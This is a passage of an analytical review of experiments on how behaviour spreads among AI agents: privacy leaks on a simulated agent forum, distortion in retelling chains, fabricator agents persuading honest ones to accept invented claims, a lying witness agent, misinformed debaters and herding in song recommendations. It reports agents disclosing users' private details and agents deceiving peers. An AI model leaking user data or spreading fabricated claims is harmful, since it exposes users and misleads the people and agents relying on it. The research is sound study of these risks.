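Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually can't make one person do something to see whether another follows. With AI agents they can, and Priyanshu and colleagues ran a controlled test that comes close to this. They froze the forum as it stood after 25 days and made five versions with different numbers of planted disclosures. GPT-5 mini wrote the planted posts, in which invented agents casually revealed details about their users. Each planted post had 1.2 times as many upvotes as the most popular existing post in its community, so agents that browsed by popularity were likely to see it.

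| Level | Planted posts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | One, in the most active community |
| 3 | One in each of the three most active communities |
| 4 | One in each of the five most active communities |
| 5 | One in every community |

In each run, a single agent explored a single version. The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI and Google with ten user profiles and limits of 10 to 50 tool calls. They also varied whether they told the agent to protect private information, and whether its account already subscribed to communities that matched its user's interests. Testing every combination took 1,000 runs per model, or 7,000 in total.

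Leakage was much higher than in the unscripted simulation. For most models, it rose with the number of tool calls. At 50 calls, it was around 50 to 60 percent for several models and 20 to 30 percent for the better ones. The user's profile made less difference, with average leakage between 27.8 and 36.4 percent across the ten profiles. The privacy instruction reduced leakage in most models without eliminating it.

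The study's most direct test of contagion would be to compare leak rates across the five levels. The agents, profiles and other posts are the same at every level, so a higher leak rate at level 5 than at level 1 would have to come from the planted posts. But the paper does not report leakage by level, so the published results don't show whether planted disclosures raised it. The researchers probably have the figures, since the study's website has a menu for choosing a level.

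The paper also gives no results for the suggested communities. Such results would help show whether agents leak more in some communities because of what others write there, or because the agents most inclined to disclose choose to join them.

Even a difference between levels would need to be interpreted carefully. Level 1 already contained the roughly 2,500 leaks from the unscripted run, so no agent visited a forum free of disclosures. The planted posts were also popular and about people's lives, and such posts might encourage personal replies even if they revealed nothing private. A better control would add equally popular posts on the same subjects without the private details.

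An even simpler experiment would show fresh agents a single thread, either with its leaking reply or with that reply replaced by one of similar length and topic that discloses nothing. If the disclosure itself raises the chance of a leak from 1.6 to 12.8 percent, about 100 replies to each version would usually be enough to detect the effect, compared with the 7,000 runs in the controlled test.

The rise in leakage over longer sessions is weaker evidence of social influence. An agent with 50 tool calls reads more disclosures by others than one with 10, but it also has more of its own earlier posts in context and may imitate them. The paper does not clearly define the leakage rate here either. If it is the share of runs with at least one leak, it would rise simply because longer runs contain more posts.

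### Why 19.95 and 45.3 percent are hard to compare

Priyanshu and colleagues' headline result is that privacy violations rise from 19.95 percent in isolated tasks to 45.3 percent in a social setting. The lower figure comes from an earlier test by other researchers. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models a user's stored memories and asked for a message to a particular recipient, such as a landlord or a loan officer. Both tests use the same ten user profiles, but they differ in almost everything else:

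| | Isolated tasks | Simulated forum |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | One message for a stated purpose | Posts and replies of its own choice |
| What the score measures | Share of a user's facts ever wrongly revealed | How often an agent's writing leaks, as marked in ten broad areas |
| OpenAI models | Apparently GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Five, including smaller ones |
| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 nano |

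The average depends on which models are included. In the isolated tasks, GPT-5 scored 25.08 percent and GPT-4o scored 14.82 percent, which average exactly 19.95 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 38.51 percent in the same test, and including it would raise the average to 26 percent.

The difference in scoring is more serious. A typical profile in the isolated test has 147 facts, so a model that wrongly revealed the same fact in every message would score less than 1 percent there. If the forum score is a share of posts, the same model would score 100 percent on the forum. The isolated test also counts a fact as revealed if the model wrongly disclosed it even once across about 45 tasks, each repeated five times, so its score is not a rate per message. GPT-5's score rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40, and reached 25.1 percent with five runs of each task.

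Models may also disclose more when they are told the recipient is an AI agent. *The Interlocutor Effect* tested four models on requests designed to extract private data. In plain text, they leaked in 83.3 percent of cases when the prompt described the recipient as a human user and in 94.8 percent when it described an AI agent. Follow-up tests did not confirm the effect for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human engineer also increased leakage, so a technical setting may be partly responsible. Still, some of the gap between the isolated tasks and the forum could come from telling models that they are writing to other agents, rather than from what those agents disclose.

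*Loose Lips* offers a fairer comparison of short and long interactions. It adapts the isolated tasks into conversations between two agents and scores one-turn and six-turn conversations the same way. Leakage was up to three times as high in the longer ones. But six turns give an agent six times as many messages to leak in, so even a threefold rise means fewer new leaks per message. This is evidence that leaks accumulate as agents keep talking, but not that agents become less careful.

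### Experiments since May 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the forum study's contagion test since it appeared in May 2026. The closest later experiment, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), looked at conversations between a user and an agent. It simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes such as age, income and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and each user talked with a support agent over 80 sessions. Agents that could consult their memory often brought up facts from earlier sessions, for example by taking it for granted that the user had changed shifts. Users then tended to confirm these facts or add details.

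To test whether the agent's remarks caused later disclosures, the researchers edited its responses for ten sessions, starting after session 40. They removed every mention of some randomly chosen attributes and kept mentions of the others. Users then stated 58 new values per 1,000 attributes whose mentions were kept, compared with 37 per 1,000 whose mentions were removed. Because the attributes were chosen at random, a shared topic can't explain the difference.

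The reduction was also 2.3 times as large as Kaneko and colleagues had predicted from the effect on the user's next message alone. A mention evidently led to further mentions in later sessions, which prompted more disclosures. The calculation from adjacent forum replies could miss a similar delayed effect because it leaves out memory.

But this loop is about one person's information. The support agent repeats what it knows or guesses about the user, and the user confirms it. That is different from Ben's agent revealing something about Ben because Ana's agent revealed something about Ana. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that one disclosure can lead to another, but it doesn't confirm that one agent's disclosure prompts another's.

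*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) builds a similar forum, also with personas drawn from Moltbook agents, but does not measure privacy. It aims to separate the effects of the model from those of the persona, and it limits how many posts agents running any one model can contribute so that no model dominates what the agents read. The forum study has no such limit. If one of its three models both posted more and leaked more, that too could have made leaks cluster.

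*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) comes closer to testing contagion by comparing paired runs that differ in what agents see in their feed. The feed made agents' wording more alike, but spreading the same amount of exposure over several sources had no reliable extra effect. It is less certain whether agents also pick up a willingness to disclose from one another, especially since an early study of Moltbook, cited by Priyanshu and colleagues, found little mutual adaptation among agents there.

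## Experiments on false claims passed between agents

A leaked diagnosis does harm because agents pass it on accurately, but a claim can also become false as it spreads, since agents usually repeat things in their own words. Some experimenters study these changes by sending a message down a chain of agents. Others plant a false claim and count how many agents accept it.

### How a message changes as agents retell it

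Psychologists ran such chains with people long before language models existed. *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), by Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, reports experiments in which one person saw a picture and described it from memory to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within the first five or six retellings. The accounts grew shorter and simpler, which Allport and Postman called leveling. The few details that people kept became more prominent (sharpening), and the story moved toward what the tellers already expected (assimilation).

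Laboratory chains may exaggerate the problem. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor outside the laboratory and found no distortion, although people did speculate and start new rumors. One likely reason is that people in ordinary life can hear a story from several others and ask them to repeat it. An agent on a forum can similarly open the original post, but one that sees only another agent's summary, or its own old memory file, is more like a participant in a laboratory chain.

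Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. Each agent received a text from the one before it and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step the researchers measured how toxic, how positive, how hard to read and how long the text was. They then asked whether different starting texts ended up alike. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

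final value = I + s × initial value

The chain preserves differences between texts when s is close to 1 and gives every text about the same value when s is close to 0. Repeating the chain moves the value toward I/(1 − s), called an attractor, whose strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, so the attractor is 0.5. A text that starts at 1 moves to 0.6 after one chain and 0.52 after two, while a text that starts at 0 moves to 0.4 and then 0.48.

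Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and rude language almost vanished within a few steps whatever the starting text. A hostile rumor could therefore lose its insults but keep its false claim, which would make it harder to spot by tone. Looser instructions made texts more alike. "Continue" had the strongest effect, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

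These measures capture style but not whether the facts survive. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. A model judge split each result into separate statements and checked them against the original. One news item, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. By round 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

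Translation chains through French, German or Dutch preserved facts much better than chains through Thai. When each round passed through four languages, only about 5 percent of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds, or 50 translations. Accuracy also declined when the models only rephrased English text. But with the temperature close to zero, so that the model almost always picked its most likely next word, a chain through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

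*Lost Before Translation* (2026) used chains of 100 AI-to-AI retellings, which are closer to how rumors travel than repeated translation through Thai. Places, organizations and central figures survived, but hedges, quotations and qualifying phrases disappeared quickly. The paper calls this certainty inflation. If Ben's agent writes that Ana's absence was possibly due to a seizure, an agent several steps later may state the seizure as fact. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader recovered almost none of what was lost.

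It is less clear how faithfully agents pass on a message when nobody asks them to be accurate. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) describes a chain of 15 agents modeled on Allport and Postman's work. The agents stayed closer to the original message than people do, and they tended to add to it, whereas people shorten it. But their prompt told them to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that the message drifted from the original significantly faster without that instruction.

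Agents lose information even when they write notes to brief a successor. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), each agent in a chain left a short account of its experience for the next. All six models lost information, and a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent did in about four attempts. Most of the loss disappeared when an agent that could read the full record wrote the note. This suggests that access to the full record matters more than the format of the note.

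*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that most chain studies use translation or social content rather than task facts that a program can check. These studies also leave out the receiver's judgment, because an agent in a chain has to pass the message on, whereas an agent on a forum can decide not to believe it.

### One fabricator and five honest agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision with 540 false claims and ten models. In each group of six agents, one agent, the fabricator, was told to defend the claim and persuade the others. The other five were "honest", meaning only that they were not told which side to take.

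Every claim concerns something that doesn't exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Rowan or a seventh member of the pop group IVE. The agents could search a simulated web, which at first held only real background pages that never mention the invented thing. The fabricator began by writing a message and publishing an article there. Ten rounds followed, each with four steps:

1. Each agent searches the simulated web for the claim and sees the top three results.
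2. It reads these results, its neighbors' latest messages and its own private memory. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and writes a message of up to 30 words.
3. It rewrites its private memory, a note of up to 300 words.
4. The fabricator publishes another article supporting the claim. Any honest agent that accepted the claim publishes one too, and later searches can return it.

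The table compares the model's acceptance of the claim when the researchers simply asked about it with honest agents' acceptance after ten rounds, averaged over three topologies.

| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
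| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

For individual topologies, acceptance after interaction ranged from 33.7 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 96.0 percent (Qwen3-32B). Larger models were not reliably safer.

Groups tended to accept or reject a claim as a whole. With Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network, all five honest agents accepted the claim in 81.7 percent of cases. Average acceptance was 84.4 percent, so only about 15 percent of honest agents accepted the claim in the remaining cases. One would expect this from five copies of one model reading similar search results.

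Acceptance rates also depended on which model played the fabricator. The researchers tested a sample of 100 claims with Qwen3-8B as the fabricator and other models as the honest agents. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10 percent of these claims, compared with 47 percent of the full set when Opus 5 also played the fabricator in the same topology. With Qwen3-8B as the fabricator, the rate for GPT-5.5 agents fell from 52 to 31 percent, while the rate for Llama-3.1-8B agents rose from 65 to 81 percent. A model's acceptance rate against copies of itself therefore reflects both how easily it is persuaded and how well it persuades.

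Agents accepted more plausible claims more often, but the difference was modest. The Qwen models accepted ordinary claims, such as that a band had a new member, 97.8 percent of the time, and claims the researchers classed as impossible 82.4 percent of the time. Their acceptance rate ranged from 98.1 percent for claims about commerce to 72.4 percent for claims about mathematics.

Changing who could write to whom had little effect on how many agents accepted a claim. This is unsurprising, since all agents could search the same web whatever their neighbors wrote. For most models, acceptance rates differed by only a few percentage points between a fully connected network, a binary tree and a network of two communities. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with rates of 47.2, 38.9 and 33.7 percent respectively. The networks differed more in how quickly agents accepted a claim. Among Qwen agents that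 accepted it after the first round, the last one in a group did so in round 3.7 on average with two communities and in round 5.1 in the fully connected network. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbors receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance.

To test whether acceptance of the claim would last, the researchers removed the fabricator before round 5 and let the honest agents continue, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. But the fabricator had already published five articles, each search returned only three results, and nothing on the simulated web contradicted the claim, so the agents had no new reason to change their minds. When the researchers added corrections aimed at the specific claim, many agents changed their minds (a later section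 covers these trials).

Acceptance was measured only by what the agents said, so the researchers also checked whether it affected later advice. For 260 of the claims, they asked the honest agents to recommend three items of the same kind as the invented one, such as three IVE members to follow. The invented item appeared in 13 to 76 percent of the answers, depending on the model and on whether the agent searched again first.

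### How much of the acceptance was spread?

All the claims in this experiment concern invented things, and the only pages about them support the claims. An agent that finds an article about a new wristband and nothing disputing it may be reasonable to believe that the wristband exists. The high acceptance rate could therefore mean that agents are updating normally on the only evidence they have.

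The low rates in the "asked alone" column don't answer this objection. A model with no information about the Rowan should answer that it is uncertain, and it can consistently change that answer when given evidence. The rates are also lower because the researchers had dropped any candidate claim that a small model, Qwen3-4B, accepted without evidence.

Their own controls are more informative. Using Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network, they switched the three sources of information on and off:

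| What honest agents could use | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 4.1% |
| Private memory | 6.6% |
| Neighbors' messages | 27.5% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Web search | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

In another control, search alone produced as much acceptance as the full setup. A model saw ten search results, one of them fabricated, and answered once without any interaction. It accepted the claim 88.1 percent of the time. Acceptance was still 83.1 percent when honest agents never published articles, so believers creating evidence for others added very little.

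For this model, most of the effect comes from five agents separately believing the same search result. In the terms of the earlier models, one source affects five readers directly, and there is little sign that the effect depends on those readers influencing one another. The rise from 4.1 to 27.5 percent with messages alone is a better estimate of how much agents persuade each other, although it also includes the effect of messages from the fabricator.

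Repetition may matter more for cautious models. In one example from the paper, a group of Claude Sonnet 5 agents encountered a claim about an Amazon division called Project Bindweed. In round 1, one agent answered that it was uncertain because only one source mentioned the project. In round 2, it found two articles, called them independent confirmation, accepted the claim and published a third. By design, only the fabricator and agents that already believed the claim could have written the second article. Treating the articles as independent confirmation was a reasoning error, even though the agent had no contrary evidence. How often this error occurs is unknown, because the researchers selected the example and ran the controls on information sources only with Qwen3-8B.

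The impossible claims do not settle the matter. One is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed that no prime exists above it. No article should convince an agent that such a number exists, but an agent could accept that somebody wrote this paper while knowing that the paper is wrong.

The most useful control to add would be a set of true claims about things too new for the models to know. An agent that rejected everything unfamiliar would score perfectly in this experiment, even though it would be useless for reading the news. Testing agents on both true and false claims would show whether they can tell good evidence from bad or only differ in how readily they believe what they find.

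### A witness who lies

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used a task in which agents do have evidence against the lie. Five agents each know part of a story in which characters move an object, and together they must work out where it ended up. In one story, about a turnip, Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, into a green pantry, while the other three agents see only earlier moves. If all five report honestly, their combined reports are enough to find the answer.

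The researchers ran 120 stories twice with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. All five agents were honest in one version, and in the other, one of the two agents that saw the last move lied about it. Among the other four agents, a majority found the true location in 72.5 percent of the honest runs but only 14.2 percent of the runs with a liar. About half of the failures with a liar ended in a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without agreement.

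Most of the damage happened before the agents began their discussion. In a private vote taken after they had read everyone's first reports, the gap between the two versions was already 49 percentage points, compared with 58 at the end. Three rounds of discussion then made honest groups more accurate, while groups with a liar mostly moved from uncertainty to the wrong answer.

The researchers also traced which report each later statement relied on. The three agents that had not seen the last move cited both witnesses about equally often, but 70.7 percent of their statements endorsed the location the liar reported, and only 25.4 percent endorsed the honest witness's. When the same witness told the truth, 61.4 percent endorsed the location it reported. The lie was also retold through more steps. By the last round, agents that relied only on the false report were on average 2.7 steps from the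 original, compared with 1.3 steps for those that relied only on the true one.

Yan and colleagues conclude that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony. But the design gives some of the lies an advantage. In a third of the stories, the liar invents an extra move after the real last one. For example, the liar, Hannah, might say that the turnip went into the pantry and then back into a bottle. Lucas reports only that it went into the pantry, which is consistent with her story, and agents are told that an object may have moved again after an agent last saw it. An agent with no reason to distrust either witness should probably believe Hannah. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, this kind of lie did the most damage, and agents recovered most easily when the liar gave an old report a false date.

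That follow-up also tested what happens when the liar leaves. When the key witness left without submitting anything, the other four agents still had enough evidence between them to find the truth in 93 of 120 stories. When the witness submitted a false report and then left, they found the truth in 37. As in the experiment with the simulated web, removing the source had little effect once its text was in circulation. Staying in the discussion helped the liar reach more agents but changed the final outcome only slightly.

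### When some agents are misinformed but nobody lies

Most agents that pass on a false claim are probably not trying to deceive anyone. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this case by having three agents debate questions of common sense, moral judgment and fact, then vote. Some of the agents first read a passage that supported a wrong answer, without being told it might be false.

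An agent working alone that read such a passage lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages and filler text of the same length usually changed accuracy by 6 points or less. The damage therefore comes from relevant false content.

A group of three with one misinformed agent did much better than a misinformed agent alone. The two well-informed agents may have corrected the third during the debate, but three agents that never talked would also do better, because two good votes outnumber one bad one. To separate these explanations, Becker and colleagues built an exposure-matched baseline. They gave the false passage to the same number of agents as in the debate, had three agents running the same model answer independently, and took the majority answer.

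To see how much voting alone can do, suppose an uninformed agent is right 80 percent of the time, a misinformed one is right 20 percent, and their errors are independent.

| Misinformed agents out of three | Majority is right, without any discussion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 10% |

With one misinformed agent, a majority vote without discussion is right 70 percent of the time. A debate that also scored 70 percent would therefore have added nothing, even though it would look robust compared with the 20 percent that a misinformed agent scores alone.

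The real debates were much like this. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models under voting. In those debates, the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. Debate helped only when two or three agents were misinformed, raising scores by up to 24 points under voting. Even then, three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 points lower after debating than a single agent that had read nothing.

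The researchers then tested whether a misinformed agent is unusually persuasive. They looked at pairs in which an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, and counted how often the uninformed agent switched to the other's answer in the next turn. Uninformed agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer no more often than to another uninformed agent's. This comparison slightly favors the uninformed agents, since an uninformed agent who disagrees is usually right. The misinformed agent had more influence overall because it disagreed with its peers far more often, in 50 to 93 percent of pairs, compared with 7 to 39 percent for uninformed agents.

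Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent switched to its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last in each turn, compared with 0 to 17 percent when it spoke first. This may be partly because agents that speak after the misinformed one have probably read its answer already, so those that still disagree have considered and rejected it. Agents that speak before it have not yet had that chance. Speaking last also gives an agent formal power in the version of the debate that ends in consensus, because the last speaker's answer becomes the group's answer.

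These results come from three open-weight models and passages that a language model wrote. For the debates, the researchers also kept only passages that two judges confirmed as misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages were three to seven times as harmful as the others. The losses therefore reflect effective misinformation rather than typical errors.

The finding that false answers are not especially persuasive seems to conflict with the experiment on lying witnesses. The results probably differ because of what the agents could check. In a debate about common sense, each agent can compare a claim with its own knowledge, and on those questions one agent with a true passage moved the group further than one agent with a false passage did. But agents cannot work out from general knowledge where Hannah left a turnip or whether Xiaomi made a particular wristband. Much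 of what agents tell each other about their users, their tasks and recent events cannot be checked this way either.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

The experiments on planted claims above test how agents themselves behave. Other researchers give each agent a human persona to study how people spread rumors. If a model rejects a rumor because it learned the facts in training, that behavior is a valid finding about agents, but it makes the model a poor stand-in for a person who never learned those facts.

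In an early example, *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) placed agents running GPT-4o-mini in four networks: a random one, a scale-free one, in which a few agents have many links, a "small-world" one, in which most links are local and a few are long, and one copied from Facebook. The first three had 100 agents and the last had 168. At each of 500 steps, one agent read its friends' posts, wrote a post and updated its belief in four rumors. The rumors included claims that a dinosaur was living in Yellowstone and that drinking three ales a day cures cancer.

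The share of agents affected ranged from 0 to 83 percent across the experiments. Rumors about history and technology, which the model could probably identify as false, spread less than those about nature and health. In the scale-free network, all four rumors spread when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most. When the starting agents and turns were random, the rumors did not spread far.

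The small-world network was the most vulnerable of the four, with up to half its agents affected, and the dense Facebook network was among the least vulnerable. A simple epidemic model would predict the opposite, since more links should mean more spread. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with many friends see more varied posts, which dilutes the rumor. That would fit a threshold model in which an agent responds to the fraction of its neighbors that believe something.

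The simulation's design makes these results hard to trust. The networks differed in more than shape. Agents had 4 friends on average in the small-world network and about 20 in the Facebook one, and because each simulation ran for 500 steps, Facebook agents got about three turns each while agents in the other networks got about five. More seriously, every agent's prompt listed all the rumors so that the agent could rate them. An agent could therefore adopt a rumor that none of its friends had mentioned, and the simulation would count this as spread. The effect of personas is also partly built in, because the prompts specified how willing agents were to believe and repeat rumors.

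*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did more to check its simulation against human behavior. The simulation imitates X or Reddit, including the system that recommends posts, and can run up to a million agents. The researchers gave agents the profiles, past posts and connections of users from 198 real Twitter cascades, each with 100 to 700 users. The simulated cascades matched the real ones with an error of about 30 percent. Their size and breadth were roughly right, but agents passed posts along shorter chains than people did. This is a significant weakness for studying rumors, because long chains give a message more chances to change.

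In their largest test, Yang and colleagues took four real news stories and wrote a false version of each. The same well-connected account posted both versions to a network of a million agents running Llama 3 8B. The simulation covered 60 steps of three minutes. For all four stories, agents wrote more posts related to the false version than to the true one, and the difference lasted.

This resembles a well-known pattern among people, but the measure is crude. The researchers counted a post as related to a story if their wording overlapped enough, giving rare words more weight. Because each false version closely resembled the true one, small differences in vocabulary could decide which story a post matched. A post debunking the false story could also count as related to it, so these figures measure how much the agents wrote about each version, not how many believed it.

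## Experiments on agents that see what others chose

In the experiments on planted claims, agents read what others wrote. On a forum, an agent also sees how many others upvoted or shared a post. A high count can help a rumor spread because forums often list popular posts first and because the count suggests to readers that others believe the claim. An agent can therefore help a rumor spread by upvoting it, even without repeating it.

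### How sensible agents can agree on a wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that copying can be reasonable for each person and still leave a whole group wrong. In the model, people choose one after another, and each has some private evidence, called a signal. They see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own signal. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model.

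Suppose agents vote in turn on whether a claim is true. Each first makes a private check that is right 70 percent of the time. If an agent's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own check.

1. The first agent votes according to its check.
2. The second agent does the same. If its check contradicts the first vote, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so it follows its own.
3. If the first two votes agree, the third agent copies them whatever its own check found, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its vote reveals nothing new, so every later agent is in the same position and also copies.
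4. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third agent starts afresh.

The first two votes are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one is right and the other wrong, the process starts again with the same odds. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 percent.

On average, agents start copying after only 3.4 votes, so a count of 1,000 votes may contain very little evidence. If 101 agents voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

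The result depends on how agents break ties. In the original paper, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7 percent. With a coin toss, the second person sometimes votes against their own signal, so two matching votes are weaker evidence, but they still start a cascade.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. If one agent publishes a check result that contradicts the majority, the majority's lead shrinks to one piece of evidence, and the next agent uses its own check again.

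Language models don't follow this theory exactly. *Steering the Herd* (2025) found that model agents overreact to private signals that contradict what they already believe, so they need stronger public agreement before they copy others, which should delay cascades. But the theory also assumes that the checks are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

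It is hard to tell whether a single popular post succeeded on merit or through early luck. The best test is to repeat the process several times from the same starting point. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with people in the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006. They divided participants among separate online "worlds" that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In each of two experiments, eight worlds showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and one independent world hid the counts. The first experiment arranged the songs in a random grid, and the second listed the most downloaded songs first. Success was more unequal and less predictable when people saw the counts, especially in the ordered list.

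Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design for agents. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favorite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

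| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Most recommended titles first, with counts |

The experiment uses 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. An upvote can show agents what others liked and also make it easier to find. Weak influence has only the first effect, so comparing the two levels of influence helps separate them.

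The first measure is divergence from independent judgment. A song's market share is its share of all recommendations in its world. If p is a song's share in an influence world and q is its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all songs. Before computing shares for this measure, the researchers add half a recommendation to every song so that q is never zero. The divergence is 0 if every song has the same share in both worlds. With only two songs, it is 0.37 if each has half the market in the independent world and one takes 90 percent in an influence world. It is 1.76 if the song that takes 90 percent has only 10 percent in the independent world.

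The second measure, unpredictability, is the difference in a song's share between two of the eight influence worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. If the same few songs gained share in every world, divergence could be high but unpredictability would be low.

### More herding than among people, and less correction

Seeing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Hashemi and colleagues found that agents' recommendations diverged, on average, about nine times as much as people's downloads under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. Strong influence increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

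Under strong influence, much of a song's success depended on which world it was in. A song's share differed between two worlds by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. The average share was only 2.1 percent. Across all 48 songs, about 57 percent of recommendations would have to go to different songs for two influence worlds to match, compared with 7 percent for the two independent halves.

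The gap between agents and people is smaller on this second measure. The eight models that did not use extended reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, but the five reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. Divergence may exaggerate the gap because it rises sharply when a song with a tiny independent share becomes a hit. In the independent worlds, agents' recommendations were already more concentrated than people's downloads, so agents probably left more songs with tiny shares.

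The choices of the first 30 agents were a better guide to later success than independent judgment was. The table shows how closely songs' market shares correlated with each, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Population | Influence | With independent judgment | With the first 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.74 | 0.88 |
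| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Under strong influence, its correlation was 0.998 with the first 30 agents and 0.12 with independent judgment.

Early mistakes matter less if later choices correct them. To test whether they do, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among agents, the correlation rose in some models and worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The agents might still have corrected themselves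 in longer runs.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and score on a general index of AI ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. If this trend holds, newer models should herd less on a simple task like this. But the models also differed in size, training and use of reasoning, so it is unclear what caused the difference in herding. The less susceptible models also did not reliably correct themselves.

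The comparison with people is only approximate. Agents recommended songs after reading the lyrics of exactly four, while people downloaded songs after listening to as many as they liked. Nobody has rerun the new version with people, so these changes may explain part of the ninefold difference. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most models did not. This would increase human divergence under strong influence, and may be why the ratio falls from nine to four. The comparisons among models are more reliable because every model had the same songs and instructions.

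Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and agents in a forum with many different models might herd less. Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four reduced mean divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, so some of the effect came from how little each agent could inspect. The experiment shows that popularity can diverge from independent judgment, but it can't show whether false claims become more popular than true ones, because no song is a correct answer.

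These agents had no incentive to be accurate, but similar behavior may also occur when money is at stake. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,878 selling cascades in a 21-day market where about 3,500 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency. They defined a cascade as ten agents selling one token within ten minutes, which is fairly loose for a market that size. The largest cascade contained 438 sales. The agents all ran one model on the same market data, which may explain much of this selling, rather than copying.

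### How many contacts have to share a post

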